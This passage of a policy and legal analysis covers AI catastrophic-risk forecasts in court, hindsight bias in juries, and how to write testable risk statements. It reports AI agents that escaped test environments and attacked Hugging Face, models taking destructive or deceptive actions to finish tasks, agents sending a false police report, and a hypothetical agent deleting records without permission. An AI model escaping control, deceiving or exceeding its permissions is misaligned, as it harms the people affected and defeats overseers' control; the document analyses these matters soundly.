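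Fortune (2026) reports that on 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide the merits of the case, so we cannot tell from the verdict whether Russell's testimony affected them.

### The suit to stop frontier AI development

On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, seeking something close to the trial Gonzalez Rogers described. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The groups must first show that they have already lost money or property because of such a practice, which a forecast of future deaths cannot do. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that staff time an organisation diverts to fighting the practice can count as a loss.

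A judge normally decides these claims without a jury, so the same person rules on whether to hear the forecast and decides how much weight to give it. Rule 702 does not bind California's courts, but they have their own ban on speculative expert opinion. In the leading case, *Sargon* (2012), an expert predicted that a small dental-implant company would have become one of the industry's leaders and earned up to about $1 billion. The state's Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the forecast because the company had never resembled the firms the expert compared it with. AI companies will probably argue that comparisons between their models and past disasters fail for the same reason.

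The plaintiffs have one advantage over Russell because courts generally let a party use a company's own statements against it. The plaintiffs should therefore be able to use Amodei's 25% estimate against Anthropic, though not necessarily against the other four developers.

To obtain an injunction before trial, plaintiffs usually have to show that they are likely to win and that waiting would cause serious harm. A risk forecast addresses only the likelihood of harm. In 2025, for example, Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. She called his claim of irreparable harm a "stretch" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) and later refused the order because it was a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

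On the second probability, a forecast written for a newspaper leaves out most of what the San Francisco judge would need:

| The judge's question | What the forecast should give |
|---|---|
| Is the harm imminent? | The chance that it happens before a trial can finish |
| Would these defendants cause it? | The part of the risk that comes from the five companies' models |
| Would the order prevent it? | The risk with and without a freeze, allowing for developers elsewhere |
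| Why believe the number? | The forecaster's reasoning, evidence and record |

Suppose an expert puts the risk of extinction at 10% over ten years, spread evenly. If a trial takes two years, the risk during that time is about 2.1%. If a freeze on these five companies would halve that risk, the order would lower it by about one percentage point. Few people would call a 2.1% risk "likely", or dismiss it as negligible when the harm is everyone's death.

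In 1986 the federal judge Richard Posner proposed a formula for weighing such harms. A court should grant an injunction before trial if

P × (harm to the plaintiff from a wrong refusal) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant from a wrong order)

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. Give the four groups a 20% chance, and suppose a freeze would cost the companies $100 billion. The harm from refusing must then exceed $400 billion. If the judge counts harm to the public and values each life at $10 million, the death of 8 billion people costs $80 quadrillion. The groups would win the injunction if a freeze lowered the chance of extinction before trial by more than 1 in 200,000.

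Few judges apply the formula literally, and this example shows one reason. The loss is so large that almost any forecast above zero would satisfy the formula, including a forecast about any other technology that someone claimed could endanger the world.

### Lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider

A federal court in Hawaii faced that kind of claim in March 2008, when Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked it to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, until someone had done more safety studies. They feared that the collider might create tiny black holes, or a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself.

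The judge dismissed the case that September without deciding whether the collider was safe. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the machine, so the environmental law that the plaintiffs relied on did not apply. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal, ruling that a speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone the right to sue in federal court. It added that an order against the US government would not have stopped the collider.

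Germany's Constitutional Court came closer to assessing the science when it rejected a similar complaint in 2010. The judges held that someone who warns of the Earth's destruction must still explain coherently how it could happen, and that a general distrust of the laws of physics is not enough. This requirement avoids the problem with Posner's formula, because the size of the feared loss cannot make up for a missing explanation.

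Physicists had a strong reply to the fears. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years with more energy than the collider produces, and those bodies are still there. But even a good safety argument may contain a mistake, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in a paper prompted by the collider. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The overall risk is then

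(0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 1 in a million,

which is a thousand times the calculated figure.

The law professor Eric Johnson argued in 2009 that judges who cannot check the physics behind a risk estimate can still examine the experts who vouch for it. They can ask whether those experts had a stake in the answer and whether earlier safety arguments had failed. These questions are also well suited to AI. For example, METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports would give a judge an outsider's assessment of how reliable the company's assurances are.

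The AI plaintiffs start from a stronger position than Wagner and Sancho did. The collider's builders denied any danger, whereas the heads of several AI companies have warned that AI is dangerous. AI developers also have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, since nothing like their future models has existed before. And some harm has already occurred. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the complaint describes AI agents that gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. California's suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, also concerns an attack that has already happened.

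An order from a San Francisco court would not bind developers in China, just as an order in the Hawaii case would not have bound physicists in Geneva. The plaintiffs would therefore have to show that stopping five companies would reduce the risk rather than shift it to other developers.

The break-ins are also much better evidence of further break-ins than of extinction. A judge who accepted only the claim about further break-ins could order the companies to secure their test systems without deciding how likely extinction is.

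## Judging an earlier estimate after harm has occurred

Many lawsuits begin after the harm has happened. Suppose an AI developer estimates a 1% chance that a model will break out of its test environment, decides that an extra safeguard is not worth the cost, and the model then breaks out. If a victim sues, the jury has to judge that decision by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. This is difficult because people who know that an event happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

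### Hand's formula

A developer that fails to take reasonable care, and causes harm as a result, is negligent. Written as a formula, Learned Hand's test of reasonable care requires a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the loss if the harm occurs. Suppose the safeguard costs $1 million, and a break-out would cause $50 million of damage. The developer should pay for the safeguard if P is above 2%. At the developer's estimate of 1%, the expected loss is $500,000, so leaving the safeguard out was reasonable. A juror who decides after the break-out that the chance must have been 5% gets an expected loss of $2.5 million and finds the developer negligent.

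The jury also sees an unrepresentative case. If 100 developers each accept a risk that really is 1%, about one of them will have a break-out and face a lawsuit, and the jury will hear nothing about the other 99.

### A flood in Duluth

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested the formula on 76 Stanford students. The students listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Unless an operator was there to raise the bridge in winter, ice or a loose boat could jam under it and flood the riverbank. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the students had to decide whether the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. The river had risen dangerously in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge.

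Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, while others heard it at a trial, after the city had decided not to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery.

| What students heard | Share who thought the operator was worth hiring |
|---|---|
| Planning meeting, no flood yet | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Trial after the flood | 58% (15 of 26) |
| Trial after the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 56% (14 of 25) |

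Most of the students at the trial therefore condemned a decision that three-quarters of those at the meeting would have made. The groups were small, and a trial encourages people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does. Students at the trial also gave higher probabilities of a flood, but students who reached the same decision gave similar figures in both settings. Some may have first decided whether the city was at fault and then chosen a probability above or below 10% to match. If jurors in an AI case do the same, arguing over whether the risk was 1% or 3% may change few verdicts.

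### Jurors and judges after a derailment

Punitive damages punish the defendant and are separate from compensation for the victim. They generally require more than negligence, such as ignoring a grave danger that the defendant knew about. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed members of the public a video about a railroad that regulators had ordered to stop using a hazardous stretch of track. A third of them were told of no accident and decided whether the railroad should have to obey the order. The rest learned that a train had derailed and polluted a river, and decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages. Half the participants answered as jurors and half as private citizens.

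Hastie and Viscusi (1998), in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, compared these answers with those of 95 state judges who considered the same case. The full breakdown comes from Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*:

| Group | Against the railroad, before and after the accident | Average estimated chance of a serious accident, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Public, as jurors | 37%, 59% | 37%, 56% |
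| Public, as citizens | 29%, 75% | 32%, 63% |
| Judges | 15%, 25% | 20%, 36% |

Hastie and Viscusi concluded that judges resist hindsight bias better than jurors and should decide punitive damages instead. But the judges' risk estimates rose by 16 percentage points in hindsight, almost as much as the mock jurors' 19. Lempert thinks the judges may have started out more favourable to business, since they had enrolled in a programme on law and economics. Exxon, which was fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over an oil spill, had helped to fund the research.

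Lempert's most serious criticism is that the people judging before and after the accident received different facts. Only those judging before it read that derailments usually do little damage, and only those judging after it learned that the railroad had already lost on negligence. These differences could have changed the answers even without hindsight bias. Hastie and Viscusi (2002) pointed out in their reply, *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, that judges and jurors had received the same two versions. That supports the comparison between judges and jurors, but it doesn't show how much of the before-and-after difference came from hindsight for either judges or jurors.

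Other research on judges is mixed. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found hindsight bias in an experiment with professional judges in a criminal case. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) asked 900 American judges whether the police had sufficient grounds for a search. Judges who knew that the search had uncovered evidence ruled much like those who did not. Detailed legal rules on searches may have helped them avoid the bias. A judge deciding what counts as reasonable care in testing an AI model has far fewer rules to rely on.

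### What an accident can properly show

It can be reasonable to revise a risk estimate after an accident. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a break-out was either 1% or 20%, and considers the two equally likely. The juror's average estimate is 10.5%. The juror then learns that a break-out occurred in the first year. That is 20 times as likely if the higher figure is right, so the juror should now be about 95% sure that it is, and the average rises to about 19%. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) argues that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. Brian Hedden's *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* questions whether the usual hindsight effect is a fallacy.

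However, negligence depends on what a careful developer could have known beforehand, and the break-out alone does not show that. An investigation might show it, for example by finding that the model escaped through a network connection that any competent engineer would have closed. Lempert similarly argues that the explosion of the Challenger space shuttle helped outsiders understand the danger, and so judge whether NASA should have recognised it.

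Lempert also suggests that hindsight may have less influence when the rate of harm is well established. If a vaccine has harmed 1 person in 50,000 over 20 million doses, a juror can compare the one injury in court with that record. A developer that estimated a 1% chance of a new kind of AI accident has no such record to show the jury.

### Larger awards against companies that calculated

Written estimates can create a further problem for companies. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, describes two experiments with 489 and 206 people eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical design, or $4 million per life. The company had kept the old design, and people had died. Participants read different accounts of what it had done beforehand:

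| The company's analysis | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued a life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer did one, but the company did not use it | 89% | $3 million |
| Used one, and explained how such studies had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

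Whether a company had done an analysis hardly changed how many participants wanted to punish it, but an analysis could greatly increase the amount they awarded. The company that valued a life at $3 million had a good defence under Hand's formula, because the safer design cost $4 million per life saved. Yet the median award against it was the largest. Viscusi suggests that participants treated the $3 million as a starting point and went higher to send the company a message.

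Jurors may also weigh the small cost of a safer part against one person's death, instead of weighing total costs against total benefits. In a case against Chrysler, the plaintiffs blamed a door latch for a six-year-old boy's death. A better latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages.

A risk analysis also helps prove that the company knew about the danger. After a trial over fires in General Motors trucks, jurors repeatedly told an interviewer that "they knew". Jurors may be right to focus on this, because under the law on punitive damages they are often supposed to consider what the defendant knew.

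Viscusi's experiments are hard to interpret because the company that did no analysis had also believed that the risk was not significant. A company that has calculated the expected deaths can hardly claim that. Participants may therefore have been punishing knowledge of the danger rather than the act of calculating. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found the results unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto, in which Ford had rejected an $11 safety change to the car.

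### What a published "1%" could cost a developer

If a developer publishes an estimate of 1% and the harm then occurs, jurors may think that the true risk was obviously higher, and they may also treat the estimate as proof that the company ignored a known danger. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that jurors made especially large errors when the probability was low and the loss was large, as in many forecasts of AI catastrophe. None of these experiments involved AI.

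Lawyers might therefore advise a developer to write something vaguer. A General Motors memo told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "catastrophic" and "apocalyptic". Company officials classified a faulty ignition switch that caused at least 13 deaths as a matter of "convenience". Viscusi suspects that earlier verdicts against carmakers over their risk analyses encouraged this culture, but acknowledges that the causal link is unknown. AI companies that call a risk "low" may have the same motive, or may just be unsure of the number.

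A company that writes nothing down also takes a legal risk. In Viscusi's experiment, 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. General Motors paid the maximum fine, $35 million, for failing to report the faulty switch.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and report critical safety incidents. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't require a numerical probability, so a developer may be able to comply by describing the risk as "low". A regulator would learn more from "1% a year". The regulator could then ask which safeguard would halve that figure, and question a competitor that reported 0.01% for a similar system.

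Courts also need to avoid rewarding ignorance. Lempert warns that holding companies liable only for dangers they recognised beforehand gives them a reason not to look for any.

Viscusi proposes protecting analyses that follow the government's methods. A company could show the jury an analysis which found that a precaution was not worth its cost, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. The company would lose this protection if it had failed to take a precaution that its analysis found worthwhile. This would be hard to apply to AI. Crash records limit how low a carmaker's estimate can plausibly be, but an AI developer without such records could obtain protection by guessing a low probability of harm. A regulator would therefore have to examine the estimate before any harm occurred.

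### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, as ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It bases this on several things that it says were true before the attack:

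- OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions to complete tasks.
- It removed or left out safeguards when testing experimental models.
- Its test environment had flaws that the models could exploit.
- In the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.
- It had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

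The last allegation is weak evidence that this attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI could have given the same general warnings if its test environment had been secure. The missed signs could be much stronger evidence, depending on how they looked at the time. If there were only a few alerts and they clearly showed agents outside the environment, OpenAI had notice of the problem. But if three such alerts were mixed in with 10,000 false alarms, they may seem obvious now only because investigators know which ones mattered. To tell these cases apart, a judge would need to see the other alerts too.

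The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Any of those incidents that OpenAI knew about before July would make the attack more foreseeable. Later ones would not, but they could support an order to prevent further attacks.

The complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the court may not have to decide whether OpenAI was negligent under Hand's formula. What OpenAI knew earlier still matters, partly because the state accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it ran its tests. Vague reassurances can therefore also become evidence against a company, as can vague warnings. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the same "meaningful risk" of losing control that Christiano described in September.

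The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". That description could support an argument that OpenAI had no clear warning before July, but it would make a similar attack later harder to excuse. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If true, this weakens any claim that OpenAI knowingly let the attack continue, but supports the claim that its monitoring was poor.

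### Tested remedies

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, the judge warned participants that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out, but this made almost no difference. Other researchers urged people to try harder or rewarded them for unbiased answers, also without success. *Mitigating Hindsight Bias* (Conklin, 2022) quotes an earlier paper that called attempts to find effective remedies "largely unsuccessful".

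Considering other outcomes seems to help more when people have to explain them. In some experiments, giving reasons why events might have turned out differently reduced hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that requires jurors to write down alternative outcomes. In a case about an AI that broke out during a test, jurors might have to explain how the same test could have ended safely.

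Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington reported in 1998 that a defence lawyer could reduce hindsight bias by warning jurors about it in the closing argument. Hastie and Viscusi doubt that such warnings would work for punitive damages, and they cite research suggesting that group discussion does not remove the bias either.

A more drastic remedy is to split the trial, so that jurors judge the precautions before they learn what happened. This could remove the bias completely, but jurors would probably guess that something had gone wrong, since people rarely sue over a missing precaution unless harm followed. Concealing an attack as widely reported as the one on Hugging Face would be nearly impossible. Withholding the outcome would also deprive jurors of the legitimate evidence that an accident can provide.

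Courts more often separate liability from the amount of damages. This can keep the size of the loss from influencing the liability decision, but jurors still know that harm occurred. In the railroad experiment, changing the damage from $240,000 to $24 million did not affect people's judgements, so hiding the amount would probably not have helped.

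## Writing a risk statement and testing whether it is understood

Warning jurors about hindsight hardly changes their answers, even though it seems sensible. Some popular ways of explaining numbers also fail to improve people's scores on tests of understanding, although people say they help. Anyone preparing a risk estimate for a committee or a court needs to know which aids improve understanding, and to test the finished statement on readers.

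### Aids that help and aids that only feel helpful

Natural frequencies have the best record so far, and an icon array can display them. For the AI test described earlier, the array would be a grid of 1,000 small symbols, one per model, with the 67 flagged models in colour and a mark on the 18 that hide misbehaviour. In 2009, Mirta Galesic, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Gerd Gigerenzer found that icon arrays helped people judge how much a medical treatment reduced a risk, whether or not they were good with numbers. Other illustrations have helped less. In a 2022 study by Summers and Wyler, mock jurors understood DNA evidence better when they heard the expert than when they read a report, but adding illustrations made no further difference.

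Charts that convert prior probabilities into posterior ones have been disappointing. Nance and Morris's chart did not help their Illinois jurors, and the chart in their earlier experiment, which used a likelihood ratio of 25, did no better. Morrison and colleagues put the median effective ratios at 4.5 to 9 without that chart and 4.1 to 5.4 with it. Both charts listed probabilities, which makes it hard to see that the likelihood ratio multiplies the odds. Morrison and colleagues recommend charts that use odds, but none of the experiments they reviewed tested one.

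The video explanation that failed in 2025 may also have been poor. Its first example began at even odds, so it could have taught viewers to mistake the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds. It also used a ratio of 4, although the expert's was 30 or 3,000. Morrison and colleagues suggest explaining the expert's actual ratio and starting from odds other than even.

How well comics work is less clear. UWE Bristol's *Comics could help explain science in court, study finds* reports that they led volunteer jurors to discuss forensic evidence in more detail and made them more confident in their conclusions. The jurors took part in online mock trials organised by the University of Dundee, in which a murder suspect's DNA was on a light switch in the victim's house. After the expert testified, jurors were still asking each other whether another person could have carried the DNA there. After reading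 the comic, they knew this was possible and began to work out who might have done it. However, the organisers had deliberately made the expert's testimony fast and technical, so a clearer expert might have taught them as much. The case also had no correct verdict, so the study could not show whether the jurors' greater confidence was justified.

Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) tested several aids for jurors in the Delaware experiment with the filmed robbery trial, reported in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*. They let 50 of the 60 juries take notes. Some of these 50 could also send written questions to DNA experts, or received a checklist of the issues or a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary. All jurors answered questions about the DNA evidence before and after deliberating.

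| Aid | Jurors who found it helpful | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Taking notes | 85% | None detected |
| Questions to experts | About 80% | None detected |
| Checklist | 69% | Higher on a ten-question test, less clearly on an eight-question one |
| Notebook | 90% | Higher on both tests, but only after deliberation |
| Deliberation | 77% | Average rose from 5.6 to 5.8 out of 8 |

The notebook looks like the best of these aids, but the evidence for it is weak. Juries with notebooks scored higher than juries without them, yet none of the five groups with aids clearly beat the group without any. Dann and colleagues also made enough comparisons for one or two to come out positive by chance. Only two of the juries with a checklist tried to work through it together, and both gave up about halfway.

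Deliberation did not help jurors with one of the hardest questions. The share who correctly rejected the claim that the DNA evidence showed "about a 1% chance" that someone else had committed the crime fell from 43% before deliberation to 32% after. Some jurors may have been weighing all the evidence by then, but a committee chair still should not count on members to talk each other out of a reversed probability. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reports that jurors with less formal education gained the most from deliberating, so discussion may be better at spreading facts than at correcting this kind of reasoning.

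Asking questions did not raise jurors' scores, but the questions can show experts what people want to know. Hans reports that jurors in 50 real civil trials in Arizona asked experts 257 questions, fewer than 6% of them about credentials or experience. In Delaware, jurors' questions were most often about the FBI's DNA database, which the experts had used to work out how rare the profile was. Legislators will probably also want to know where a number came from, and a written statement can include the source in advance.

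### A forecast for a legislative committee

Everything in this example is invented. A committee is considering a bill that would require AI developers to test whether their agents can attack power grids. A witness submits this statement: "Experts say there is up to a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe, because AI is advancing so fast." The table breaks this statement into parts and shows a fuller version beside it.

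| Part | Poor version | Fuller version | What the change repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "an AI catastrophe" | AI agents cut off electricity to at least one million people in this country for 48 hours or more. | Readers could imagine anything from job losses to extinction |
| Period | None | From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031. | Readers would each assume their own period |
| Conditions | None | The main estimate assumes that the law stays as it is. A second estimate assumes that the bill passes. | Members could not see what the bill would change |
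| Number | "up to a 10% risk" | The median estimate is 2% over the five years, or about 0.4% a year. If the bill passes, it is 1% over the five years. | "Up to" presented the highest estimate as the group's view |
| Range | None | The six estimates under current law were 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2.5%, 4% and 10%. They show how much the forecasters disagree, and are not a margin of error. | Readers could not see that most estimates were far below 10% |
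| Whose judgement | "Experts say" | Committee staff chose four security researchers and two forecasters with published records. Each answered separately. No such attack has happened, and all six consider the evidence weak. | Readers could not ask who the experts were or how sure they felt |
| Reasons for a higher figure | "AI is advancing so fast" | AI agents have broken into well-defended computer systems, and power companies are slow to fix known flaws. | The original reason did not explain how the harm would happen |
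| Reasons for a lower figure | None | Engineers can run many power stations by hand, and most groups capable of such an attack have no wish to make one. | Readers heard only one side |
| What would change it | None | A successful attack by agents on one power station would raise the median to about 5%. Disconnecting control systems from the internet would bring it below 1%. | Members did not know what to watch for |

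The forecasters think the bill would lower the risk by one percentage point. If such a blackout would cost $20 billion, that reduction is worth $200 million on average over the five years. Members can compare this amount with the cost of the tests. A member who doubts the tests would achieve so much can challenge the 1% estimate without rejecting the 2% estimate.

Many people will see only the first sentence of a risk statement, so it should make sense on its own: "The median estimate of six forecasters is a 2% chance that AI agents will cause a two-day blackout affecting a million people by the end of 2031, if the law does not change."

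Developers can make their claims more precise in the same way. Barrett and colleagues recommend defining "unacceptable risk" with numbers, such as a probability above X% of losing more than $Y billion. Once a company has chosen X and Y, legislators can object that they are too high.

### A test result for a court

In the second example, also invented, the company whose records disappeared sues the developer of its AI agent. The developer's expert writes: "We tested the agent extensively and found no evidence that it deletes records without permission. Our detection software is 94% accurate."

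| Part | Poor version | Fuller version | What the change repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer tested | "the agent" | We tested version 4, which the company was using, in a copy of a typical records system. | The court could not tell whether it was the same version |
| Trials | "extensively" | The agent did 300 different filing tasks, once each. | The test could have been ten tasks, or one task repeated 300 times |
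| Failures | "no evidence" | Our software flagged 7 of the 300 runs. An outside engineer examined all seven and found no unauthorised deletion. | The court did not learn that there had been any flags |
| Missed deletions | "94% accurate" | In a separate check, staff made 100 unauthorised deletions, and the software missed 20 of them. | One accuracy figure concealed a high rate of misses |
| False alarms | Included in the "94%" | The software also flagged 8 of 400 runs that contained no unauthorised deletion. | The court could not see that about six false alarms in 300 runs are normal |
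| Upper bound | None | If the agent made unauthorised deletions in 1.2% of such tasks, a test like this would still find none about one time in 20. | Readers could take "no evidence" to mean "never" |
| Differences from real use | None | The company's agent worked for days at a time and could delete whole folders. Ours did short tasks and could delete only single files. | Readers would assume that the test resembled the company's office |
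| What does not follow | None | This result does not show that the agent never deletes records, that there is only a 1.2% chance that it deleted these, or that an employee did. | Readers could turn a result about the test into a conclusion about the case |

The last row matters because even a very reliable agent can be more likely than an employee to be responsible. Suppose the agent makes an unauthorised deletion in 0.1% of tasks and employees do so in 0.02%, and the agent and the employees each do half the work. The agent is then five times as likely as the employees to have made any particular unauthorised deletion. The pattern in the logs, with its likelihood ratio of 6, would raise those odds to 30 to 1. These odds are compatible with the developer's clean test result.

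### A comprehension test before the hearing

Experts are poor judges of whether they have explained their subject clearly, and readers often overrate their own understanding. A short test can reveal misreadings in time to rewrite the statement. Aides who have not worked on the bill would be suitable test readers for a statement to a committee. A statement to a court could be tested on people eligible for jury service, who should hear it on video instead of reading it.

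These questions are for the blackout forecast:

| Task | Question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the claim | What might happen, by when, and on what condition? | AI agents cause a long blackout for a million people by the end of 2031, if the law does not change |
| Choose the correct inference | Which is right? (a) There is a 2% chance that AI agents will cause such a blackout. (b) If such a blackout happens, there is a 2% chance that AI agents caused it. | (a) |
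| Place the number on a scale | Where does the estimate belong on a scale with marks at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and certain? | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| Make it ten times larger | What would follow if the estimate were ten times larger? | The chance would be 20%, and the expected damage would be ten times as great |

The correct and reversed inferences use almost the same words, because people tend to agree with whatever resembles the text they have just read. For the court statement, the correct version would be "The software flags about 2% of runs that contain no unauthorised deletion." The reversed version would be "About 2% of flagged runs contain no unauthorised deletion." In the invented test, none of the seven flagged runs contained an unauthorised deletion, so a juror who reversed the figure would believe 2% when the correct figure was 100%.

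A reader who answers the tenfold question with "I would support the bill at 2% or 20%" has expressed a view about policy and may still have understood the numbers. The tester should then ask how the expected damage would change. In the court example, an upper bound of 12% instead of 1.2% would mean that the test ruled out much less, not that the agent was ten times as likely to have deleted the company's records.

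There is no established pass mark, but a reasonable one is 40 correct answers from 50 readers on each question except the choice between two inferences. About half of the readers who guess on that question will get it right, so 40 correct answers could come from 30 readers who understood and 10 of the 20 who guessed. A mark of 45 on that question allows for guessing. A version of the statement that only 70% of such readers would understand still has about an 8% chance of reaching 40 on any one of the other questions. If several readers make the same mistake, the writer should fix the wording even if the statement passes.

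To test whether a rewrite has helped, the tester should randomly assign readers to the old version or the new one. The poor forecast gives no period, so readers asked about the period should be marked correct if they answer "it doesn't say" and wrong if they supply a year. Fifty readers per version are usually enough to detect an increase in correct answers from 50% to 80%, but detecting one from 70% to 80% takes about 290 per version. A small office should therefore test only large changes. Morrison and colleagues suggest that researchers start with online volunteers and later test real decision-makers in person, an approach that would also suit a legislature's research staff.

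### Selective quotation, length and persuasion

Outside court, advocates will usually quote one line whatever the document says. Hubinger's post gave the event and the period, and some headlines still dropped the decade. A fuller statement gives advocates more to choose from, since a campaigner could accurately quote the 10% from the blackout forecast and a lobbyist the 0.5%. But it also lets everyone else correct them. In US federal courts, a party can insist that the jury also hear the rest of a statement when fairness requires it. Legislatures and newspapers have no such rule, so the best protection there is a first sentence that remains accurate when quoted alone.

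Longer statements may also lose readers. Dann and colleagues advise experts to keep explanations of DNA brief and simple, because many jurors complained of "technical overload" about matters that neither side disputed. This is a good reason to omit laboratory procedures and other details that would not affect anyone's conclusion, but the event and the period are worth keeping because they take only a few words. A writer who is unsure about a sentence can test the statement with and without it, and cut it if readers understand both versions equally well. A witness with only five minutes to speak can read out the first sentence and hand over the rest in writing.

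The hardest objection to answer is that choosing a format is a form of persuasion. In the German experiment, natural frequencies reduced both errors and guilty verdicts. Galesic and her colleagues found that icon arrays made medical risks seem less serious than numbers did. Park and Feigenson reported in 2013 that PowerPoint slides helped mock jurors remember the evidence but also made them easier to persuade.

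Barrett and colleagues recommend telling an executive that a harm has a 10% chance of happening, not that it has a 90% chance of not happening, because the more positive wording may encourage risk-taking. This slants the estimate toward caution, which a company may reasonably want from its own managers. An official who briefs a legislature has less justification for slanting the estimate, because it is for the legislators to decide how much risk to accept. The official can give both chances in only a few more words, as in "a 2% chance that it happens and a 98% chance that it does not."

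No format is neutral, but some are easier to justify than others. Helping people understand the evidence is a good reason to use a format, even if some of them change their votes as a result. But when people understand two formats equally well, choosing one because it wins more votes is manipulation. A lobbyist could misuse the comprehension test by ignoring the scores and keeping whichever version produced the most support. A legislature's research office can guard against this by settling its format before it knows whether an estimate is high or low, and by publishing every version it tested along with the scores. Opposing experts in a lawsuit could agree on a format before either runs a test.
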